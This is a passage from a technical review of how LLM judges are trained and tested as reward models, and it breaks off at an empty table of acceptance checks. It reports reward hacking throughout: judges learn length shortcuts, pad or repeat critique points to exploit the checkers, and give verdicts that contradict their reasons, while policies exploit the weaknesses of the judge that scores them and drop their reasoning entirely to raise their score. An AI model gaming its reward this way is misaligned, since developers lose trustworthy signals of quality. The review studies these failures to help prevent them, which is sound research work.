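| Judge | Own rationale | Filler | Other rationale: match with the image shown | Other rationale: match with the other image |
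|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.601 | 0.651 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| 7B, score reward | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| 7B, ordering reward | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.576 | 0.593 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, score reward | 0.819 | 0.806 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, the judges followed the wrong rationale almost completely. After training, the smaller judges largely ignored the rationale and scored the image itself, but the larger judge still followed the rationale more than the image.

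The filler column shows why a single test isn't enough. A misleading rationale changed the untrained judges' verdicts, but the judges did just as well with no meaningful rationale, so a rationale can influence a verdict without being necessary for it.

Training on scores made the 7-billion-parameter judge's rationales more informative but reduced their influence on its verdicts. The untrained judge's correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876 when it received the trained judge's rationales. Giving the trained judge the untrained judge's rationales lowered its correlation only from 0.893 to 0.879. At 32 billion parameters, the same swap lowered the trained judge's correlation from 0.819 to 0.659, so it still relied on its own rationales.

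Li and colleagues also planted cues during training and found that outcome-only training taught the judge a shortcut based on length alone. They put a neutral sentence in the prompt either once or eight times, and for about 90% of images the longer text went with a higher rating. The judge trained on this data reached 0.891 when the cue pointed the right way and 0.594 when they reversed it. A control trained with the same text in random order stayed between 0.822 and 0.825.

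Training with random cues had the opposite effect. Before training, an unverified rating of 4.5 or 1.5 in the prompt moved the judge's score by 0.82 points on average. After training on data in which the rating had no predictive value, the effect fell to 0.007 points. Balanced data worked better here than in the experiment with claims about majority opinion, where rewarding accuracy alone left the model unchanged.

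The findings may not transfer fully to text. A model can detect blur in an image without reasoning about it, but checking a proof usually takes several written steps. This may be why thinking helped Qwen3 most on reasoning and hard chat pairs. Results from other tasks are also mixed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks and found no general increase in how much its answers depended on its reasoning. Where the answers depended strongly on the reasoning after training, they had already done so before training.

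A test on text judges could use the same design. The researcher would save the judge before and after training, remove the conclusion from each rationale, and compare how often the verdict changes after a factual edit with how often it changes after a harmless rewording. If those rates were 45% and 10% before training and 25% and 10% afterwards, the verdict's dependence on the stated facts would have fallen from 35 percentage points to 15. Swapping rationales between the two versions would show whether the content of the rationales had improved during training. The researcher would also need several training runs, because *Why2Speak* found larger differences between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards.

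## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Outcome-only training can leave a judge's verdicts intact while its reasons get worse. An obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasons too, and three groups published ways of doing this in early 2026. All three methods compare the judge's rationale with a reference and give no reward for good reasons that end in the wrong verdict. They differ mainly in the reward they give for a right verdict with bad reasons.

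### Three reward formulas

The Qwen team's method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trains the judge on HelpSteer3 pairs and matches its reasons with the human ones one to one, as in the team's test. A small Qwen model does the matching. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the list earns a score called average precision,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_k P_k\,h_k,$$

where $H$ is the number of human reasons, $h_k$ is 1 if the judge's reason number $k$ has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that have one. Suppose there are four human reasons. A judge that matches three of them with its first, third and fourth reasons scores $(1 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac34)/4 = 0.60$. If the same three matches come third, fourth and fifth, the score is only 0.36. The full reward is

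$$R = \mathbf{1}[v = v^*] \times \mathrm{AP}.$$

Lai and colleagues use a stricter reward in their method, R-Align:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[v = v^*] \times m,$$

where $m$ is 1 if a second model finds the decisive factors of a reference judgment in the rationale, and 0 if it doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference judgments for the training pairs, as it does for the tests. Having Gemini check every output during training would cost too much, so OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B does that instead.

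*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls its method RM-NLHF and adds a bonus instead of multiplying:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format,}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,}\\ 1 + \lambda b & \text{if the verdict is right.}\end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the main points of the judge's critique match those of the human critique with an F1 score above 0.5, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. GPT-5-mini extracts and compares the points.

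Only 36,255 of this paper's 164,062 training pairs have human critiques. In a trial on HelpSteer3, the researchers gave half of the pairs the bonus and the other half the plain verdict reward, and the judge did worse than when every pair got the plain reward. They therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward $\hat R$ from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. On pairs without a human critique, the reward for a right verdict is $1 + \max(0, \hat R - 1)$.

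Because the judge's critiques change during training, the researchers update MetaRM at every step on fresh outputs that have human critiques, then use it on the rest. In the half-and-half trial, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 53.5% over seven benchmarks without MetaRM, 54.9% with a frozen MetaRM and 55.5% with an updated one.

### A lucky verdict under each reward

The earlier group of eight outputs for the French Revolution pair shows how the rewards differ. Two outputs chose A and named the historical inaccuracies in B, four chose A because of its organisation or for no stated reason, and two chose B. The table gives each output's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. These values hold if the sound rationales list the inaccuracies first and $\lambda$ is 1. Lai and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, so the advantages in their column are those GRPO would compute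 from their reward.

| Output | Verdict-match | Qwen team | R-Align | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, names the inaccuracies (2 outputs) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.73) | 2 (+1.41) |
| Right verdict, style or no reason (4 outputs) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (0.00) |
| Wrong verdict (2 outputs) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.41) |

When the reward multiplies the two scores, training discourages a right verdict with a style-only rationale exactly as much as a wrong verdict. The bonus is gentler on these style-only outputs, whose advantage in this group is zero with $\lambda = 1$ and still slightly positive, +0.23, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

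With multiplication, if none of the eight outputs for a hard pair names the inaccuracies, they all earn 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair, even if some verdicts are right and others wrong. With the bonus, it would still learn the verdict. On easy pairs, where all eight verdicts are right, the verdict-match reward gives no training signal, but all three of these rewards can, because the reasons may differ.

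### Gains over outcome-only training

The Qwen team trained judges of two sizes with each reward, keeping the other settings the same. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.8% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench with outcome-only training and 82.9% with the combined reward. The 30-billion-parameter judge's average rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. Most of the gain came from JudgeBench, where the smaller judge improved from 70.0% to 79.1%, judging 32 more of the 350 pairs correctly. Its RM-Bench score rose from 83.6% to 86.7%.

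The two kinds of training produced almost the same verdict reward, so the difference between them appeared only on other tests. We would expect this if outcome-only training had taught a shortcut.

The combined reward also improved the judge's reasons, but mostly in its training domain. It raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.2505 to 0.3718, whereas outcome-only training had lowered it. On the creative-writing pairs, which are outside the training domain, consistency rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526, and with 207 pairs, a gain that small could be chance. The combined reward's main benefit there was preventing the decline that outcome-only training caused.

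Outcome-only training had made it common for reasons to praise one response without any comparison. With the combined reward, such praise fell to 0.05% of the reasons. Some of this drop must come from the references, because they list only faults.

The gains in Lai and colleagues have a different pattern. The table compares outcome-only training with R-Align on the same pairs, in percent.

| Test | Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness |
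|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 8B | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 14B | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 8B | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 14B | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 |
| PPE-Preference | 8B | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 |
| PPE-Preference | 14B | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 |

Spurious correctness fell everywhere, and on HelpSteer3 the larger judge's rate ended well below the untrained model's 40.0%. But five of the six accuracy figures changed by less than a point. Rewarding reasons therefore improved these judges' explanations without making their verdicts much more accurate. The improvement in explanations may also be partly stylistic, because Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing.

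The gain from RM-NLHF is smaller than it appears in the ablation table. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that the 7-billion-parameter judge averages 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the higher average excludes WPB, a writing test on which the judge scored only 55.2%, and the lower one includes it. Over all seven tests, the averages are 63.4% and 61.6%, a gain of 1.9 points. The judge's scores improved most on RewardBench 2, by 3.2 points, and on HREF, a test of instruction-following, by 2.8. Its LitBench score improved by 0.4.

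The same correction also weakens the paper's finding that training MetaRM on pairs without critiques hurts the judge. That version averaged 63.3% over all seven benchmarks, practically the same as the full method.

Hong and colleagues cleaned the HelpSteer3 preference dataset and found that about 918 of the 1,553 remaining validation pairs were exact copies of training pairs. A judge rewarded for matching human reasons could therefore have been trained on many of the test pairs and their reasons. Unless researchers remove the overlap, improvements on HelpSteer3 may partly reflect memorization, so results on other datasets deserve more weight.

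### How judges exploit a reward for reasons

The simplest alternative is to reward only the reasons and let the verdict follow from them. The Qwen team tried this, but the reward didn't require the verdict to agree with the reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a milder version of the problem. The researchers dropped the outcome reward on pairs without human critiques and used only MetaRM's prediction. A Qwen judge did about as well as before, but a Llama judge fell from 52.0% to 35.6% on RewardBench 2.

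Matching rules create further loopholes. The same researchers first measured overlap by recall, the share of human points that the judge's critique contains. The judge learned to write very many critical points, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also penalizes unmatched points. With longer training, the judge began to repeat the same point, its outputs became extremely long, and its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repetition first.

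The Qwen team's average precision has a similar gap. An unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the score, because the formula adds up only the matches. The team limits the judge to five reasons in testing but sets no limit in training. But late matches add less to the score than early ones, so padding the list raises the score less than it would under plain recall.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, published in November 2026, closed this gap and measured what each safeguard contributed. Their judge works through four stages in one output:

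1. It lists the differences between the responses, quotes the passages concerned, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria for this pair.
3. It evaluates both responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and gives a verdict.

A much larger Qwen model wrote 50,000 examples of this format for the judge to imitate. To write the criteria, it was given the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, which made it harder to invent criteria that favoured a response it already preferred. The researchers discarded examples whose verdict disagreed with the gold label or whose quotations didn't appear in the responses.

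Reinforcement learning then used 5,000 pairs of intermediate difficulty, which the judge had got right in two to six of eight attempts. If the reference contains $K$ pieces of evidence and the judge makes $M$ claims, only the first $\min(M, K)$ claims count. A small checking model matches each claim with at most one piece of evidence and gives each match a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

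$$R = \mathbf{1}[v=v^*]\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma^*}s_{ij},$$

where $\sigma^*$ is the best set of matches. With three pieces of evidence, a judge that lists eight claims and matches the evidence with its second, fifth and seventh scores one third. Without the limit it would score 1.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge. All the versions trained by reinforcement learning start from the same imitation stage.

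| Training | Differences listed per pair | Spurious correctness (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.2 | 11.5 | 73.5 | 84.2 |
| Outcome-only | 2.5 | 21.6 | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| Verdict and evidence scores added | 3.8 | 10.2 | 74.0 | 85.1 |
| Multiplied, no limit on claims | 8.1 | 6.8 | 75.2 | 85.8 |
| Multiplied, one claim may match several | 3.5 | 9.4 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
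| Full method | 3.3 | 5.1 | 76.1 | 86.1 |

Without the limit on claims, the judge listed more than twice as many differences and did slightly worse. When the two scores were added instead of multiplied, good evidence could earn reward even with the wrong verdict, and both accuracy and reasoning got worse. The comparison with outcome-only training is better controlled than in the other papers, because both judges had already been trained to imitate the larger model. However, only the combined reward included evidence from that model.

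Chen and colleagues describe the reference evidence as human-verified, but the checks described above confirm only the verdict and the quotations. A difference between two responses can be real and accurately quoted without being the reason people preferred one of them. On HelpSteer3 pairs, where another Qwen model turned the annotators' views into reference evidence, the full method recovered 79.6% of the core evidence and outcome-only training recovered 54.1%.

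### Making a few human critiques go further

Human critiques are scarce, and MetaRM reduces each one to a single number. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead trains a model to write the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It uses 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with labels only.

A second model, the verifier, compares the judge's critique with these points. It marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $a$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique scores

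$$q = \frac{2a}{2a+u+2e},$$

so misstating a point costs twice as much as leaving it out. With three matched points, one missing and one incorrect, $q$ is $6/9$, or 0.67. A right verdict earns $1+\lambda q$, a wrong one earns 0, and an invalid format earns −1. Claims outside the list of points don't affect the score, so the formula doesn't penalise padding. The trained judge's critiques were nevertheless about as long as those of the other judges.

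When every output in a group reaches the wrong verdict, neither score helps, because they all earn 0. The method then picks one failed output, shows the judge which points that output missed or got wrong, and has it try again. The prompt doesn't reveal the gold label. If the new verdict is right, the new output replaces the old one and gives the group a training signal. But with only two possible verdicts, changing a wrong verdict always makes it right, so some of these successes may be luck.

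The model that writes the points also keeps learning. On pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when scoring the judge's outputs by its points gives the same ranking as scoring them by the human reasons. On the other pairs, it gets a higher reward when its points give higher scores to outputs with the right verdict.

Li and colleagues compared their method with outcome-only GRPO and with their own runs of two earlier methods. The figures are percentages averaged over seven benchmarks.

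| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen team's reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two earlier methods did no better than outcome-only training here, which weakens the case that rewarding reasons reliably improves verdicts. This failure to replicate isn't decisive, though, because the Qwen team's reward needs human reasons, so the judge trained with it saw only a fifth of the pairs. The researchers also trained small add-on modules instead of the whole models, and they had an interest in their own method doing best.

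Li and colleagues also tested the Gemma judge with parts of the method removed, and averages can be computed from their results. When the extra reward and the guided retries applied only to pairs with human critiques, the judge averaged 67.4%, the same as outcome-only GRPO. When the checker, the model that writes the points, stopped learning after its initial training on 12,000 critiques, the average fell to 66.7%, slightly below outcome-only GRPO. The gain depended on extending the supervision to pairs without human critiques and on updating the checker, as the RM-NLHF trial had also suggested.

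The judge averaged 68.2% accuracy when trained with the guided retries but without the score for reasons. Its share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques was 25.8%, compared with 17.1% for the full method. Adding the score for reasons therefore raised accuracy by about two points and lowered that share by 8.7 points.

### Learning from the comment word by word

All these methods still turn a written comment into one reward for the whole output. Hong and colleagues avoid this with position-selective self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. "Position" here means a place in the judge's own text, not the order of the responses.

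The judge writes an evaluation as usual. At each token, the researchers compare its probabilities for the next token with those of the same model when it can also read the annotator's comment $z$. If $s_t$ is the prompt and everything written before token $t$, and the output has $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big),$$

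where KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Training moves the judge towards the informed copy. It uses no verdict reward and no checking model.

The comment has the most effect where the judge names its criteria. Text that names or defines criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference. In one case, a comment that a response was difficult to read led the informed copy to predict "Readability" as the next criterion with near certainty. In another, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 83% as a criterion for a story, but with a comment about verifiable facts, the informed copy also gave some probability to "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

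The researchers suspected that copying the first kind of change would teach the judge to memorise particular words. For each position they calculated how much the comment reduces the model's uncertainty,

$$\Delta H_t = H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)-H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They then ignored the 70% of positions with the highest values and trained on the rest. The table compares this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO with the verdict-match reward, for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

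| Test (%) | Dr. GRPO | All positions | Selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Comments helped where the judge has to decide what matters, while the verdict reward worked better on some tests where the criterion is clear. Which positions are ignored seems to matter, since ignoring a random 70% gave an average of 79.6%. The memorising explanation is less certain, because ignoring 30% or 50% of the positions hardly improved on using them all, and almost all the gain appeared at 70%.

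The informed copy also has an unfair advantage, because an annotator's comment usually reveals which response won. Liu and colleagues found that critiques written with the answer in view sometimes took shortcuts, and a judge could learn to do the same here. Hong and colleagues report that selecting positions made the judge use a wider range of criteria, but they don't measure whether its reasons match human ones, so their results are more direct evidence of better verdicts than of sounder reasons.

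### Errors and costs of checking

A reward for reasons depends on the accuracy of the model that checks them. Lai and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B's checks matched Gemini 3 Pro's with an F1 score of 90.7 on RewardBench 2 but only 83.5 on HelpSteer3. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, GPT-5-mini computed the training bonus, and its checks matched the human labels for 42 of the 49 critiques tested.

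Random mistakes of this size do limited harm. In the earlier example with noisy labels, careful comparison matched 70% of them and choosing the longer response 75%, so Rad and colleagues' $J$ was −0.05 and training favoured the shortcut. Now suppose that the reward also requires a checker's approval, and that the checker accepts 90% of sound rationales and 20% of unsound ones. Then

$$J = 0.70\times0.9-0.75\times0.2 = 0.48,$$

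and training favours careful comparison. But a judge can learn to exploit a systematic mistake. If it finds a kind of unsound rationale that the checker always accepts, $J$ becomes $0.63-0.75=-0.12$, and the shortcut wins again. The repeated critiques in the RM-NLHF experiments were an exploit of this kind.

Developers also have to pay for the references. The Qwen team's reward needs human comments on every pair, which the team names as the method's main limitation. R-Align and *RIGHTDIFF* replace most or all of the human work with a stronger model. This makes their gains harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, which outcome-only training doesn't provide.

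Checking also takes time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a training step for a 7-billion-parameter judge took 156 seconds with the verdict reward alone and 289 seconds with the added scoring. Scoring outputs while the judge was still generating others cut the 289 seconds to 196. For a 32-billion-parameter judge, the added scoring raised the step time from 655 to 766 seconds. None of the methods needs the checker after training.

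### Order and length bias

None of the six papers reports a flip rate or separate accuracies for the two response orders in its main experiments. Better reasons don't guarantee a low flip rate. Human comments often list faults in both responses, so a judge could do the same and then always choose A. On balanced data, it would still earn the full reward for its reasons on half the pairs. A developer could require a correct verdict in both orders before giving any credit for reasons, but none of the six methods does this.

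The evidence on length and style is indirect. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that reasons about style alone became more common with outcome-only training, but returned almost to their original level with the combined reward. This measures the reasons a judge writes, but length can affect the verdict without being mentioned in them.

RM-Bench comes closer to testing for reliance on style, because it varies the length and formatting of the responses. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, outcome-only training raised the score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, while the full method raised it to 76.1%. One would expect this if outcome-only training made the judge rely more on style and the evidence reward made it rely less. Separate scores for pairs in which the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted would test that explanation, but the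 paper gives only overall scores and scores by subject.

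## Testing the judge as a trainer of other models

A benchmark tests a judge on responses collected in advance. When the judge is used to train another model, called the policy, the policy's responses change in reaction to the judge's verdicts. Each new batch contains more of whatever the judge rewarded in the last one. A shortcut that rarely affects verdicts on the benchmark can therefore end up deciding most of them during training.

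Suppose a judge scores each response as $q + 0.2\,\ell$, where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length, both measured in standard deviations across the benchmark's responses. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the judge picks the better of two responses with probability

$$1-\frac{\arctan 0.2}{\pi} = 0.94.$$

The length bias lowers the judge's benchmark result by only 6 points. But a policy can usually lengthen its responses far more easily than it can improve them. If its responses become five standard deviations longer, their score rises by 1.0, enough to hide a one-standard-deviation fall in quality. Almost no benchmark responses are that long, so the benchmark result doesn't reveal this problem.

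### Two judges with similar accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, the largest judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, with Qwen3-14B, a general model prompted to judge. The two models are almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B has much higher spurious correctness, which is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reasons.

| Test | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B (%) | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B (%) |
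|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The researchers then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with one that another model had written in advance, and the policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. A response also received −1 if it was longer than the other one by more than a set limit, which ranged from 60% for short answers to 40% for long ones.

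The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction-following and conversation, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues think the second policy learned to exploit superficial cues that RRM-32B rewarded. The length limit makes ever-longer responses an unlikely cause. However, the judges also differ in size and training, and the paper doesn't report the order in which the judge received the two responses, so position bias, which was severe in the smaller RRM-7B, may have contributed.

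### How much the correlations show

Lai and colleagues also calculated the correlation between judges' benchmark results and the average scores of the policies they trained. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale. The figures were 0.382 and 0.924 on RewardBench 2, and 0.220 and 0.963 on PPE-Preference.

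These correlations appear to have been computed from seven judges. The paper gives no count, but it tabulates policy results for six judges besides RRM-32B, and adding RRM-32B with a policy average of about 54.8 reproduces the published correlations on all three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues trained four of the seven judges themselves, two of them with R-Align, their reward for matching rationales. With so few judges, the 95% interval for the correlation on HelpSteer3 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 for accuracy and from 0.7 to 0.99 for the stricter measure.

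The contrast also depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation for accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises to 0.81, while the correlation for the stricter rationale measure falls to 0.90. Accuracy therefore predicted the results fairly well among the six related Qwen3 judges but failed on RRM-32B, the only judge outside that group. That failure matters because a developer might well choose RRM-32B for its benchmark scores, but one case can't establish how well the rationale measure would predict results for other judges.

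### Results by judge

The table averages the results for the other six judges. The checkable tests are AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and IFBench, which cover mathematics, science, coding and precise instruction-following. The conversation tests are WildBench, Arena-Hard-v2 and MultiChallenge, which other language models score.

| Judge that trained the Qwen3-8B policy | Checkable tests | Conversation tests | All eight |
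|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training had raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points. But the policy trained with this judge did slightly worse overall than the one trained with the original judge, and 3.5 points worse on the checkable tests. A developer choosing between the two judges by benchmark accuracy would have picked the worse trainer. This reversal did not occur with the larger judge.

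R-Align produced the best average at both sizes, but not the best score on every benchmark. Compared with the outcome-only judge, the smaller R-Align judge trained a policy that scored lower on IFBench (26.9 against 30.3) and MultiChallenge (51.7 against 55.0). The larger one trained a policy that scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench (49.4 against 50.1). The untrained 14-billion-parameter judge produced the best MultiChallenge score, 58.6.

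All six judges lowered the average score on the checkable tests, so the overall gains came entirely from conversation tests whose scoring models may share the judges' preferences. The paper reports one result per judge, and differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar comparison on Arena Hard v2. The Qwen team trained the same starting model with two judges, one rewarded only for outcome accuracy and the other also rewarded for matching human reasons. The starting model scored 41.12% on creative writing, which rose to 62.00% with the first judge and 69.08% with the second. On hard prompts, the score rose from 12.61% to 19.10% with the first judge and 21.22% with the second.

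The creative-writing intervals don't overlap (60.3–63.6% and 67.5–71.0%), but the hard-prompt intervals do (17.5–20.9% and 19.6–23.4%), so the second judge's advantage on hard prompts is uncertain. The Qwen team suggests that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that an outcome-only judge doesn't check carefully. The intervals cover only the test uncertainty for one training run and don't measure how much repeated runs would differ.

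### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether written reasoning makes a judge a better trainer. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and used those judges to train policies. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. Some of the reasoning judges learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the rest were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Those trained with reinforcement learning alone closely resemble outcome-only judges, because their reward depended only on how close their score was to gpt-oss-120b's, apart from a penalty for invalid output.

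Agreement with gpt-oss-120b below is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | How gpt-oss-120b rated the resulting policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Poorly by the end |
| 14B, score only, given criteria by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Poorly by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Poorly by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Poorly by the end |
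| 4B, reasoning, copied first | 85.9 | Highly |
| 8B, reasoning, copied first | 89.3 | Highly |

Agreement did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement trained poor policies, and the two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results. Every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it.

The high ratings in the last two rows don't mean that the policies wrote good answers. The researchers read about 100 outputs from one policy and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in gpt-oss-120b's judging. That policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. A high score from a second language model is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, and the same caution applies to the Arena Hard gains in the other papers.

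In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found almost the opposite ranking for creative writing. They trained reasoning judges by GRPO from verdicts and answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but policies trained with the answer-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

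Both studies found that reasoning judges trained only on outcomes were poor trainers despite good test results. They disagree about the other judges, possibly because they used different evaluators. Raychev and colleagues rated policies with an answer-only model trained by supervised fine-tuning, just like their answer-only judges. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning model whose reasoning the successful judges had copied. In each study, the judges that resembled the evaluator did best. A small follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

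Their results also show that a comparison between judges can depend on when the policies are evaluated. Training with GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy trained with the improved judge reached a peak Elo rating, calculated from pairwise comparisons, of 803. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the original judge. Some earlier, less accurate versions of the trained judge also produced better policies than later versions did.

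### Which errors the policy picks up

Some of a judge's mistakes spread more than others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Across 814 runs, they measured how much of each mistake's effect on the training questions carried over to new ones.

When a judge accepted particular wrong answers, only about 9% of the effect carried over, because the policy mostly memorised each answer for its own question. When the researchers rewarded long wrong answers, 67% carried over, and responses to new questions became longer in all eight runs. When they rejected correct answers to certain kinds of question, 77% to 87% carried over. Shortcuts based on length or question type are therefore much more dangerous than scattered mistakes that reduce the judge's accuracy by the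 same amount.

A judge's errors on very few examples can change how the trained model behaves. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training on these verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, although none of those questions was in its training set. In a controlled version with a more lenient grader, changing only the twelve verdicts raised this refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or refusal rates, and a majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it because the judges were unsure about the same answers.

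These judges returned a probability instead of writing reasons. Yue and Vance studied only short answers, so they didn't establish whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing.

### A strong judge with side effects

The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* did unusually well in tests, scoring 90.8% on RM-Bench, against 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Its score fell by 7.7 points between the easy group and the hard group, where style favours the worse response, compared with 16.6 points for the larger judge.

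The developers also kept position bias out of the policy's reward. They arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a ring and compared each with its two neighbours, so every response appeared first in one comparison and second in the other. This takes 16 judgments, while comparing every possible pair would take 120.

Training against this judge raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the policy's scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short answer from a passage. It still found the answers about as often as before, but it put them in sentences, which added a median of 9 to 17 tokens. When asked to translate into English, it wrote in the Latin alphabet 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the source text instead of translating it.

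A preference for full sentences may be acceptable in a judge of conversation, but it became harmful when the policy also wrote full sentences for tasks that need a bare answer. The policy's reward also contained terms for script, repetition and reasoning length, so the judge may not have caused every change. The developers later recovered 81% of the losses by training the policy to imitate an earlier version of itself.

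The judge couldn't see the policy's hidden reasoning, so the developers tried to control its length with a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The bonus did more damage than the bias it might have prevented. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. The developers settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous length limit.

### Acceptance checks and their costs

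These results justify running five checks before using a judge to train another model. None of the studies establishes a passing score, so the most useful baseline is often the same judge before its own training.

| Check | Warning sign | Cost |
|---|---|---|
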